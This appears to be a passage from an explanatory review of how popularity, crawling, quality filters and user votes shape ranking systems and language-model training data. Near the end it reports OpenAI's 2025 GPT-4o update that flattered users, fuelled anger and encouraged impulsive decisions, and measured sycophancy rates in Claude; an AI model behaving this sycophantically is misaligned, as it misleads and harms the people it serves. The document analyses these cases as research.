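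### When badly served users leave

Users can also stop using a system that serves them badly, and then they stop supplying data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this as

users next round = current users × retention rate + newcomers,

applied to each group separately. The retention rate falls as the model's errors for that group rise. Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 newcomers per round, and the proportion of users who leave equals the error rate. With error rates of 10% and 50%, the groups settle at 10,000 and 2,000 users. The second group then supplies only a sixth of the data, although it makes up half of the newcomers.

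Retraining can make this worse, because minimizing average error gives less weight to a group as it shrinks. It can even create a gap between groups that start out equal. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, half the users want the model to output −1, the other half want +1, and the error is the squared distance from what they want. The model outputs the average, 0, which serves both groups equally. But if one group happens to become slightly larger, the average moves towards it, so it loses fewer users and becomes larger still. At the retention rate in the example, a small imbalance grows by about 10% per round at first, and the output eventually settles at one group's preferred value. Someone who saw only the final data might conclude that the other group had always been small.

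The team also tested an autocomplete system with 1,000 participants, who copied out tweets in either African-American English or standard American English and said whether they would keep using the system. The team then used the answers to simulate how the two groups of users would change over time. Retention for African-American English was about 70% with ordinary training and 85% with a method that gives more weight to the examples the model handles worst. But nobody actually left, and the researchers assigned the tweets to participants, who may not have spoken the dialect. The experiment therefore supports the link between poor service and wanting to leave, but the team inferred from the simulation that the group would shrink over time.

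### Should exposure follow merit?

One response to these problems is to decide how much attention each item should get instead of simply sorting by predicted appeal. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define an item's exposure as

Exposure(i) = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the system puts item i in position j, and vⱼ is the proportion of users who look at that position. Fairness of exposure means dividing this attention among items or groups according to a chosen rule.

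In Singh and Joachims's main example, a site ranks six applicants for a software job. Employers find the three men relevant 80%, 79% and 78% of the time, and the three women 77%, 76% and 75% of the time. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first. Under a standard formula for attention, the men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39. The women get 45% less exposure (Singh and Joachims give the gap as 30%), though their average relevance is three percentage points lower.

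A site could give both groups equal exposure by randomly alternating between rankings. In this example, that would make the list only about 0.4% less useful to employers, by a standard measure. But if the women were relevant only 1% to 3% of the time, the same rule would fill about half the list with applicants few employers wanted. Singh and Joachims therefore also consider making each group's exposure proportional to its average relevance. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of such methods, points out that this type of rule rests on the value judgement that items should get only the exposure they "deserve" based on relevance.

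But sites often estimate relevance from clicks, which depend on exposure. Suppose people like two items equally, and the items start in first and second place. With the attention curve from earlier, they get 64% and 36% of the clicks. If the site treats clicks as a measure of merit and allocates exposure in proportion to them, the items will get the same shares of exposure and clicks in every later round. The rule looks fair at every step but only preserves the original order. *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* (2019) makes the same point about merit-based rules in general and proposes correcting the click data for position bias while enforcing the rule.

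Singh and Joachims acknowledge that their method assumes the true relevance is known, and point to techniques for correcting click data. If those corrections work, they resolve the circularity, but people can still disagree about whether clicks measure merit. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) questions whether relevance is an adequate proxy for worthiness. In the job example, Singh and Joachims note that the men's three-point advantage could exist because 3% of employers are biased against women. A perfect correction for position bias would preserve that advantage.

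Predicted preference can also be a poor basis for deciding what to show users when the only aim is to serve them. On Timee, a Japanese platform for one-off shifts, workers save job listings as favourites and get a notification when a firm posts a shift. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, found that when workers were recommended the listings they were most likely to save, attention was concentrated on popular listings with few real openings. They designed a system that gave more exposure to listings with active, unfilled shifts, and tested it in a randomized experiment across prefectures. More workers were matched with jobs, and workers were also more likely to save the listings they saw.

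## How popular web content gains weight in pretraining

Most web pages never reach a language model's pretraining data, because a crawler, the program that downloads pages, can fetch only part of the web, and developers discard most of what it fetches. Links, votes and copying make some pages far more prominent than others, and the crawler and later filters can preserve, increase or reduce that prominence.

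### Which pages the crawler fetches

Many developers start with data from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived billions of web pages since 2008 and offers them for free. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) examined 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 used a filtered version of this data. More than 80% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) for OpenAI's GPT-3 came from Common Crawl. The archive is only a sample of the web. In August 2023, Common Crawl's database listed about 25 billion addresses, and a monthly crawl fetches three to five billion.

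To choose among them, Common Crawl scores each domain by its harmonic centrality. For a domain v, this is

H(v) = Σᵤ 1/d(u, v),

where the sum runs over all other domains u, and d(u, v) is the smallest number of links that lead from u to v. A domain that links directly to v adds 1 to v's score, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and a domain with no path to v adds nothing. The score affects both whether a domain appears in a crawl and how many of its pages the crawler fetches.

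Descriptions of the score differ on the direction of the links. Burns (2026), writing for Common Crawl in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, says that a high-scoring domain can reach many others in a few steps. Baack, who interviewed the organization's main crawl engineer, describes the links as pointing to the domain. Baack's version is more plausible, because otherwise any site could raise its score by linking to more sites.

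If 100,000 domains link to a hub, and the hub provides a new site's only incoming link, the new site's harmonic centrality is about 50,000, with 1 coming from the hub and 1/2 from each of the 100,000 domains. A site with links from 50 blogs that nobody else links to scores only 50. A link from a prominent site can therefore raise a site's score much more than links from many obscure ones. The same is true of PageRank, the score Google developed for its search engine, in which each page divides its score among the pages it links to. Common Crawl publishes both scores but considers harmonic centrality harder to manipulate, since spammers can inflate PageRank by creating many pages that link to one another.

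This ranking carries the web's existing inequality into the archive. If well-linked sites attract new links faster, as in preferential attachment, then some of that inequality comes from compounding. But fetching a page does not give it more links, so the crawler mainly selects pages rather than compounding their advantage. Common Crawl partly offsets the inequality by adding points to addresses it has never fetched or has not fetched for some time. Even so, Baack reports that about half of each crawl consists of addresses from earlier crawls. Top domains such as Wikipedia are always included, while lower-scoring ones appear in some crawls but not others.

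Burns argues that frequent crawling gives a site more appearances in the archive and so a larger share of training data. Marketers now consult the scores when deciding which links to seek. If this works, it could create a feedback loop in which sites with the money to pursue prominence become more prominent. But Burns does not measure the effect on training data, and repeated captures of an unchanged page should add little weight once developers have removed duplicates.

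Popularity explains only part of what is missing from Common Crawl. *The New York Times* and Facebook are very prominent but block the crawler from most or all of their pages. Because Common Crawl operates from the United States, sites with several language versions may send it the English one. It also misses pages on sites it does cover. *Data Scout* (2026) describes a crawler that searches for pages on a chosen subject. Of 1,000 pages it found, 3.3% were on sites that never appear in Common Crawl, and another 59.9% were missing even though Common Crawl had other pages from the same site.

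### Removing copies

Developers throw away most of Common Crawl. *DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced DCLM, a public testbed for comparing ways of turning it into training data. The raw pool contains 240 trillion tokens, and the team's recommended corpus, DCLM-Baseline, keeps 3.8 trillion, or less than 2%. The team first applied simple rules against spam and broken text, then removed duplicates, and finally used a classifier to keep the highest-scoring 10% of the remaining documents.

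Removing duplicates takes away one of the most obvious advantages of popular text. If 1,000 sites republish the same news story, a model trained on the raw archive would process that story 1,000 times. Deduplication leaves one copy, or a few if the sites have edited it. The DCLM team did this to reduce memorization and make the data more varied, but it should also weaken the link between how widely people copy a text and how much it affects the model.

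However, this step removes only repeated wording, so if 1,000 journalists each write their own article about a film star, all 1,000 articles can stay. The DCLM team also tested a stricter method that removes documents with similar information, which would presumably remove more text about popular subjects. The score on their main set of benchmarks was 27.1 with this method and 27.5 without it, so a developer who cares only about benchmarks has little reason to use it.

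### Filters built on votes

Votes come in at the last step. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built WebText, the training text for its 2019 model GPT-2, by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. OpenAI never released WebText, so the researchers studied a public replica and found that 1% of its 311,000 domains supplied 75% of its documents. The largest site, the BBC, supplied only 1.5%, but most of the leading sites were British and American news outlets. In 2016, Reddit's users were 71% male and 59% aged 18 to 29.

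The three-vote rule limited the effect of a big lead, because a post with 30,000 votes passed the same test as a post with three. The rule was much more sensitive to small leads. Most Reddit posts in Glenski and Weninger's experiment finished with a score of 2 or less, so a single early vote could plausibly decide whether a page got into the training data.

To filter Common Crawl for GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish random Common Crawl pages from a reference set of Wikipedia, books and pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts. Pages that resembled the reference set were then more likely to enter the training data, even if they had no Reddit votes themselves.

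DCLM's classifier works similarly but uses different examples. The team trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples and half random web pages. The positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from high-scoring posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that the Reddit examples pair each question with its top-scoring answers. DCLM's team used the votes to choose examples for a filter, whereas other developers use Reddit votes directly as preference labels.

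A 7-billion-parameter model trained on data selected by the DCLM classifier scored 41.0 on benchmarks, compared with 37.5 when the classifier was trained on a reference set like GPT-3's and 34.7 when it was trained on Reddit-linked pages alone. *GneissWeb* (2025) and other projects have since adopted the DCLM classifier, so the few hundred thousand examples it was trained on now influence several training corpora.

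But the classifier may have learned largely to recognize a format from these examples. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) found that the words that raise a document's score the most include "Why", "Answer:", "Question:" and "Describe". *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier on the same kinds of examples and found that many documents given a 0% chance of being high quality were well written and informative. They looked like ordinary web pages, which the classifier had learned to treat as the negative class.

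An early lead in votes may have decided which answer to a particular question became an example. Over many thousands of questions, this luck should mostly average out because no one style of answer gets the early votes every time, but the shared tastes of the forum's voters remain. The classifier probably transmits those tastes, along with the question-and-answer format, much more than the luck of individual posts. If so, the main cause is selection, since developers chose one community's favourite answers as a standard for the whole web.

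### Whose pages the filters remove

To find out whose writing such a filter excludes, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's classifier and used it to score 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was small. The average score was one percentage point higher if the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher, if home values were twice as high, or if the school was four times as large. But the effects can add up. By the same estimates, a school in an entirely urban area where 60% of adults have degrees would score about nine points higher than a similar school in an entirely rural area where 20% do.

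Together, the school and neighbourhood factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had larger effects. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by five points. The classifier's scores were also a poor measure of quality in other senses. News outlets with good and bad records for accuracy received similar scores, and the scores for English-language exam essays depended far more on which question the student had answered than on the examiners' marks.

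*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested more filters on a much wider range of writers. It used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to work out who ran each site, then applied six quality filters and four filters that detect English to a page from each site. One of the quality filters used Reddit-linked pages as its reference set. Keeping only the 10% of pages that this filter scored highest retained 43% of game developers' pages and 35% of data scientists'. Removing only the lowest-scoring 10% discarded 31% of home inspectors' pages and 26% of estate agents'. This is roughly what one would expect if the filter had learned what Reddit users like to read about.

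The filters favoured the powerful inconsistently. Pages from people in higher-prestige occupations got slightly better quality scores. But nearly all the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organizations' pages, even on the same topic, and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its pages' scores. The English detectors removed pages from Asia more often than pages from other regions. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because many of the Asian pages mixed English with another language.

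The evidence on dialect is more worrying. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public corpora for African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. An automatic detector found it in between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents. These figures are probably too high, because when native speakers checked a sample from one corpus, they found features of the dialect in only 23% of the documents the detector was most confident about. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The native speakers also thought that about half of the texts with these features were unlikely to be by a native speaker.

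The right share is hard to determine, since people who speak a dialect often write in a more standard form, but filtering makes the shortage worse. Deas and colleagues compared the widely used C4 corpus with a version made without its banned-word list. By their counts, the list removes about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that the detector labelled as African American Language. They also tested 16 newer model-based filters, and 13 were more likely to remove such texts than texts in the English associated with white Americans. Still, they suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters, because transcripts of everyday speech are rare online.

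These findings differ in how well they apply to current corpora. Deas and colleagues measured DCLM-Baseline directly, along with FineWeb and the main pretraining mix for OLMo 2, and found the dialect in 0.01% to 0.03% of documents. Some of the AboutMe results should also carry over, because DCLM uses the rule-based filters from an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb, and these include rules that Lucy and colleagues tested. Those rules removed 47% of pages from fashion sites but only 19% of pages from legal ones. The school newspaper figures are the least likely to carry over, because they describe GPT-3's reference set and newer classifiers use other examples. The companies behind the leading commercial models do not release their training data, so outsiders can't run the same checks on it.

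### From exposure to judgments of popularity

Even after this filtering, some subjects appear in the training data far more often than others. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) reports how often named people, places and other entities appear in Dolma, an 11-terabyte public corpus. About two-thirds of those with English names appear fewer than 1,000 times, while about 5% appear more than 100,000 times. These differences affect which facts models recognize. One model trained on Dolma correctly accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego. Across many such pairs, a larger model recognized a fact more often when the sentence started with the more common name.

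Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked whether exposure also affects which things a model considers popular. To measure exposure, they counted mentions of 2,000 entities (people, places, organizations, artworks and products) in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models. They then asked each model which entity in a pair was more popular and converted its answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between these scores and exposure was 0.795, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship.

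That figure comes from a sample that left out the middle. For each type of entity, it included only the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most out of 5,000. A model that always ranked the common entities above the rare ones but ordered each group at random would still have a rank correlation of 0.75 with exposure. The high overall figure therefore shows mainly that the model can tell famous entities from obscure ones. The correlation was 0.31 among the rarest entities and 0.51 among the most common, so exposure also predicts finer judgments, but much less well.

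Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow exposure more closely than they follow real-world popularity, which they measured by visits to Wikipedia pages. Page visits had a correlation of 0.755 with exposure overall, but only 0.10 among the rarest entities. However, these figures compare exposure with the judgments and with page visits, not the judgments with page visits, which would be the natural way to test the conclusion. People also write more about things that interest them, so the effects of exposure and popularity are hard to separate without changing the training data.

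Judging something popular is different from preferring it. A model can correctly say that a film star is better known than a local poet without recommending the film star more often or writing more like one. Exposure could still affect preferences in other ways. Preference training starts from a reference model that already gives common wording higher probability, and reward models may inherit some values from pretraining. But a correlation between how often something is mentioned and how famous a model judges it to be is not evidence of either effect.

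### Are well-linked pages better training data?

Researchers have tested several times whether models learn more from well-linked sites, and so far the results mostly suggest that they don't. A developer might defend giving these sites extra weight by arguing that people usually link to good pages, so a model should learn more from them. If that were true, the loss of obscure pages would at least have a benefit.

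In *CRAW4LLM*, Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) simulated different crawlers on 900 million pages from a commercial search engine's index. They trained a small model on the 20 million pages each crawler fetched, and compared it with a reference model trained on pages sampled from the top 10% of the index, as rated by DCLM's classifier. The model trained on the pages with the most incoming links reached 69.5% of the reference model's benchmark score, lower than the 78.1% reached by the model trained on randomly chosen pages. The model trained on pages from a crawler guided by DCLM's classifier reached 95.3%, which is less surprising because the same classifier had selected the reference model's training pages.

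The DCLM team found that keeping the top 20% of pages by PageRank lowered their benchmark score from 27.5 to 26.1. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) reports that the team also divided documents into five groups by PageRank, and that no group did better than a random sample. The same paper tested crawls ordered by PageRank and by harmonic centrality, the score Common Crawl uses, and found limited gains from either.

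Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, looked at whether central and peripheral sites might both be useful for training. Their method, WebGraphMix, scores sites by how often they lie on the shortest path of links between two other sites. Facebook, YouTube and Wikipedia score very highly, while a dance-film company and a personal writing blog score near the bottom. The researchers trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on different selections and tested them on 23 tasks.

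| Training data | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 39.8 |
| Central sites only | 39.4 |
| Peripheral sites only | 40.0 |
| Half central, half peripheral | 41.4 |
| Top sites by a substitute for PageRank | 39.6 |
| DCLM's classifier alone | 42.3 |
| DCLM's classifier combined with the even mix | 43.8 |

Central sites alone did slightly worse than a random sample, and peripheral sites did slightly better. With a second measure of centrality, peripheral sites scored 40.5 and central sites scored 39.2. These results don't support the idea that well-linked sites are better training data.

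The advantage of the even mix is less certain. It was the best of ten selections based on centrality alone, so it probably benefited from luck. More than half of its gain over the random sample came from three of the 23 tasks, which involved common-sense questions, matching brackets and logic problems from a law school admission test. When Badoni and colleagues used the same mix to train a model with 412 million parameters, the model scored 31.5, compared with 32.5 for one trained on a random sample. They suggest that larger models can make better use of varied data, but two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and both models are tiny by current standards.

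All these experiments also started from already-cleaned collections. Yu and colleagues used pages selected for a search engine's index, and Badoni and colleagues used text that had passed rules against spam. A random sample of the raw web would contain much more junk. Common Crawl's director told Baack that crawls ten times as large would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in more junk, and the crawler can get stuck in networks of interlinked spam pages. Centrality may therefore be useful for deciding which pages to fetch, even if it is a poor guide to what a model should learn from. Once the spam is gone, developers could give obscure sites more weight without lowering benchmark scores much, if at all.

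## Votes and user feedback as preference labels

Votes helped determine which pages went into the DCLM and WebText datasets. Developers also turn votes directly into preference pairs, treating the answer with more votes as the preferred one. Forums supply millions of these pairs for free, while paid comparisons are expensive. But a forum voter may have seen only one of the two answers, whereas a paid annotator reads both before choosing.

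### Upvotes as labels

An early large-scale attempt came from Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained reward models on public data before training them on small, specialized datasets, in order to need fewer human comparisons. For Reddit, they took pairs of comment threads that differed only in the last comment and labelled the one whose last comment had more upvotes as better. This gave them 1.1 million pairs. For another 1.4 million pairs, they used Wikipedia edits instead of votes, and labelled the version of a passage after an editor had removed suspected vandalism as better than the version before.

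The largest source, with 5.8 million pairs, was Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each answer got a score of

log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number,

plus 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted it. Answers with negative votes got −1. Any two answers to the same question with different scores could form a pair. The logarithm ignores modest differences between popular answers, since 50 and 80 upvotes both give a score of 6. But 0 upvotes and 1 upvote give different scores, so a single vote can decide a label when hardly anyone has voted, which is when chance matters most.

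With only 500 pairs from the final task, models with more than about a billion parameters did clearly better if they had trained on the public data first. Askell and colleagues got better results when they labeled one answer in each pair of forum answers good and the other bad, instead of using the forums' exact rankings. This raised accuracy on the final tasks by about five percentage points with 500 pairs and two points with 5,000. They suspect that a model trained on a forum's full ranking has to unlearn part of it when the next task ranks answers differently.

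### Fifteen million pairs

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, used votes as preference labels on a much larger scale in *WorldPM*. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. They scored answers by upvotes minus downvotes and counted the asker's acceptance as one more upvote.

They chose Stack Exchange after training three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, each on 800,000 pairs from a different forum. The table shows how often each version picked the right or preferred answer in other people's test pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

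| Training data | Arena users' votes | Checkable answers | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Quora after filtering | 62.2 | 62.9 | 76.1 | 85.4 | 74.4 |

Arena is a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The last three columns are general tests of reward models. Stack Exchange beat the other two forums on all five tests. For the last row, the team removed the Quora pairs where an existing reward model disagreed with the votes, and Quora then scored roughly as well as Stack Exchange. Wang and colleagues think Stack Exchange needed less filtering because of its stricter quality control.

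Wang and colleagues did not use an existing reward model to filter their main dataset, because doing so would have trained the new model to reproduce the old one's judgments. They also trained a model on only the pairs that the filter would have removed, whose labels contradicted the reward model. It chose the wrong answer about as reliably as an ordinary model chose the right one. They interpret such disagreements as real human preferences that conflict with the reward model's. But a model trained on these pairs would probably learn the opposite of the reward model's judgments whatever had caused the disagreement. For example, some answers may have had more votes because they were posted first.

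WorldPM doesn't control for posting time, so it can't rule this out. The closest check is a comparison of vote margins. On most tests, a model trained on pairs one or two votes apart did about as well as one trained on pairs at least 11 votes apart, though it did worse on RewardBench (79.9% against 85.2%). If everyone voted independently after seeing both answers, a wide margin should be much better evidence of a preference than a narrow one. The small difference might mean that wide margins partly reflect exposure, or that narrow margins are reliable enough when there are hundreds of thousands of them.

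With more training data, the models became steadily better at spotting answers with planted errors or irrelevant content. The largest model also improved on all the tests with checkable answers. But on subjective tests, which used Arena users' votes, trained annotators' ratings and GPT-4's judgments, the models' errors levelled off early or increased.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to style. Early in training, their model got 82% of pairs right when Stack Exchange voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then rose slowly on pairs where the shorter answer had won and stayed about the same on the others. As the model relied less on length, it agreed less with judges who favoured long answers. Adjusting for length and formatting put the 72-billion-parameter model ahead of the 7-billion one on most of the subjective tests,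 but adding training data still brought no improvement.

A likely reason is that the extra votes all came from the same kind of people. Fifteen million pairs can be used to estimate very precisely what Stack Exchange voters like, but if Arena users like something else, collecting more pairs from Stack Exchange will not correct this selection bias.

Forum votes can still be a good starting point. After fine-tuning on about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators, the 72-billion-parameter model agreed with 66.7% of Arena votes if it had first trained on the forum data and 64.8% if it had not. Adding WorldPM to Alibaba's training process also raised a model's creative writing score from 73.5 to 78.1 on an in-house test. Wang and colleagues conclude that further progress on subjective questions depends more on better annotation than on more forum data.

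### When the later comment wins

Stanford's Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues built from Reddit, does try to deal with posting time. It contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 forums, on subjects ranging from cooking to legal advice. Earlier comments tend to score higher because more people see them. SHP therefore keeps a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. (One line of its documentation states this condition backwards, apparently by mistake.)

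Suppose 1,000 people see comment A, which gains a net 6 points per 100 views, and only 300 people see a later comment B, which gains 10 points per 100 views. A ends up with 60 points and B with 30, so a label based on the totals would favor A, even though people who saw B liked it more. SHP discards this pair because the later comment has fewer points. If 700 people had seen B, it would have 70 points, and SHP would keep the pair with B labeled as preferred. That label is fairly safe, since B got more points from fewer views.

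The rule avoids a wrong label in the first case but doesn't recover the right one. It also discards every pair in which the earlier comment scored higher because it was better. SHP includes only scores and times. If Reddit's data also included view counts, a developer could divide points by views and keep both kinds of pair, much as a search engine can correct clicks for position.

Display order can also make the rule fail, because a later comment does not always get fewer views. If comment C arrives after A but gets a few quick upvotes, it can move to the top of the page, where most readers see it first. If C then gets 1,000 views at 7 points per 100, and A gets 500 views at 10 points per 100, C wins by 70 points to 50. SHP would keep this pair and label C as better, although A was more popular with the readers who saw it.

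Herding is another problem because Reddit shows comment scores. The Stanford team, citing Muchnik and colleagues, warns that SHP's labels may therefore differ from what people would choose if they voted independently. The number of labels affected is hard to estimate because early down-votes had a clear effect on comments in Glenski and Weninger's Reddit experiment, but early up-votes did not.

As with the Reddit examples behind DCLM's classifier, random errors should mostly average out, but these errors may not be random. If a forum's most active members usually answer first, their style gets extra exposure across many questions, and a reward model could learn to prefer it. SHP's rule should reduce this bias, but Askell and colleagues and the WorldPM team describe nothing that would.

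The rule also can't change who votes. As the Stanford team acknowledge, Reddit's users are mostly male and come disproportionately from rich, Western, English-speaking countries. Both comments in a pair needed a score of at least 2, so a comment that nobody upvoted could not appear even as the rejected answer. The team also found posts by taking the 1,000 highest-scoring ones on each forum and searching for similar ones, which favours questions the forum's users already liked.

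Preferences may differ even among these forums. The Stanford team say that a model trained on votes about cooking will be poor at predicting votes about cars. Wang and colleagues found that training on Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone worked about as well as training on the whole network, but they tested that model on general benchmarks, not on predicting how another forum's members will vote.

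### Thumbs up for flattery

A company with its own chatbot can ask users directly to rate its answers. ChatGPT, for example, has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users don't see how others rated the same answer, so this feedback avoids herding, but it mostly records whether a user liked an answer at the time.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included several changes, one of which was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping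 sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

A simple example shows how adding a modest amount of feedback could do this. Suppose the total reward is

(1 − w) × main reward + w × user feedback.

If a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 2 points lower on user feedback, the weight on user feedback determines which answer scores higher overall. With weight w on user feedback and 1 − w on the main reward, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points when w is 0.2, and the flattering answer leads by 0.2 when w is 0.4. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a reference model that produces both equally often, the optimal policy produces the frank answer about 55 times as often as the flattering one in the first case, and the flattering answer about 7 times as often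 as the frank one in the second. These numbers are only illustrative, because OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

OpenAI's usual tests didn't catch the sycophancy. Automated evaluations of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The A/B test was unlikely to expose the problem because it was based partly on thumbs ratings and user preferences, and so measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

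This is good evidence that OpenAI considered user feedback a contributor, but weaker evidence of how much it contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI didn't report results from training the same model without the thumbs data, which would have isolated the effect. It also didn't say how many users press the buttons or how they differ from those who never do.

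In 2026, Anthropic studied conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance and found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them. The figure was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality, according to passages from the study that Simon Willison quotes. These figures do not show whether training on user feedback caused the sycophancy.

### Who votes on Arena

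On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side, and can vote for one, call it a tie or say that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. This removes the main distortions in Reddit's totals, because voters see both answers and can't be influenced by a running score or a famous name.

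Arena's voters are self-selected, though. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that the data reflect people's decisions to use the site and then to vote. Many answers on such sites get no vote. Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, recorded about 208,000 reactions across 641,277 turns of conversation (*What Wins a Vote?*, 2026). Some of the turns without a reaction probably led to a later vote, but many users may have left without voting.

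People who vote often also have more influence. Arena's *FAQ* invites visitors to cast as many votes as they like and describes them as a diverse community that includes students, researchers and everyday users. Their diversity is hard to check. The public log that researchers used for one large study identifies voters only by a code derived from their network address, and has no information about age, sex or country.

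There is some indirect evidence about who uses Arena. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) say in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that its users lean towards software developers. They cite a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. They also found that the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024, far above Russian speakers' share of the world's population.

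These shifts can affect the results. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) found that votes agree much more within a language than across all languages, so a model could rise or fall in the overall ranking because more Russian speakers had started voting, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

Individual voters' standards can change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on models that stayed the same throughout. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The increase also appeared when the same voter was followed over time, although voters were identified by network address, which may represent several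 people.

Voters' choices between the two answers were more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This is reassuring for training on Arena's preference pairs, but less so for training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With a thumbs-up, much as with a "both are bad" vote, users judge an answer against whatever standard they have in mind, so its meaning may change as they get used to better models.

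### Who gets the data

Arena's votes affect more than its public ranking of models. The site has told its users that their preferences have already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. It shares conversations with developers after removing identifying details, and it also sells them evaluations. Developers have unequal access to this information. Singh and colleagues studied about two million Arena comparisons involving 243 models, and estimated each developer's share of the data from how often its models took part.

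OpenAI received about 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7%, and another 41 that were fully open source received 8.9%. The most frequently shown model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of comparisons on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. Developers that serve their own models see every prompt those models receive. Those whose models run on another company's servers may have to rely on public data or request a 20% sample.

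Testing several versions of a model in secret also brings in more data. Meta tested 27 unreleased versions shortly before it launched Llama 4. When the AI company Cohere increased its test versions from one to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on Arena.

To see whether such data help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data, varying only the share that came from Arena. They compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. The model won 23.5% of the time with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30%, and 49.9% with 70%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%. The Arena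 data apparently made the model better at Arena-style questions without making it more knowledgeable.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It says that any developer may test as many versions as the site has capacity for, and that large companies test more because they build more. It also objects that the training experiment used an AI judge instead of human votes. This is a fair criticism, although Singh and colleagues note that rankings on those 500 prompts closely match Arena's own. The experiment makes it likely that Arena data would help a model win human votes, but it doesn't measure how much.

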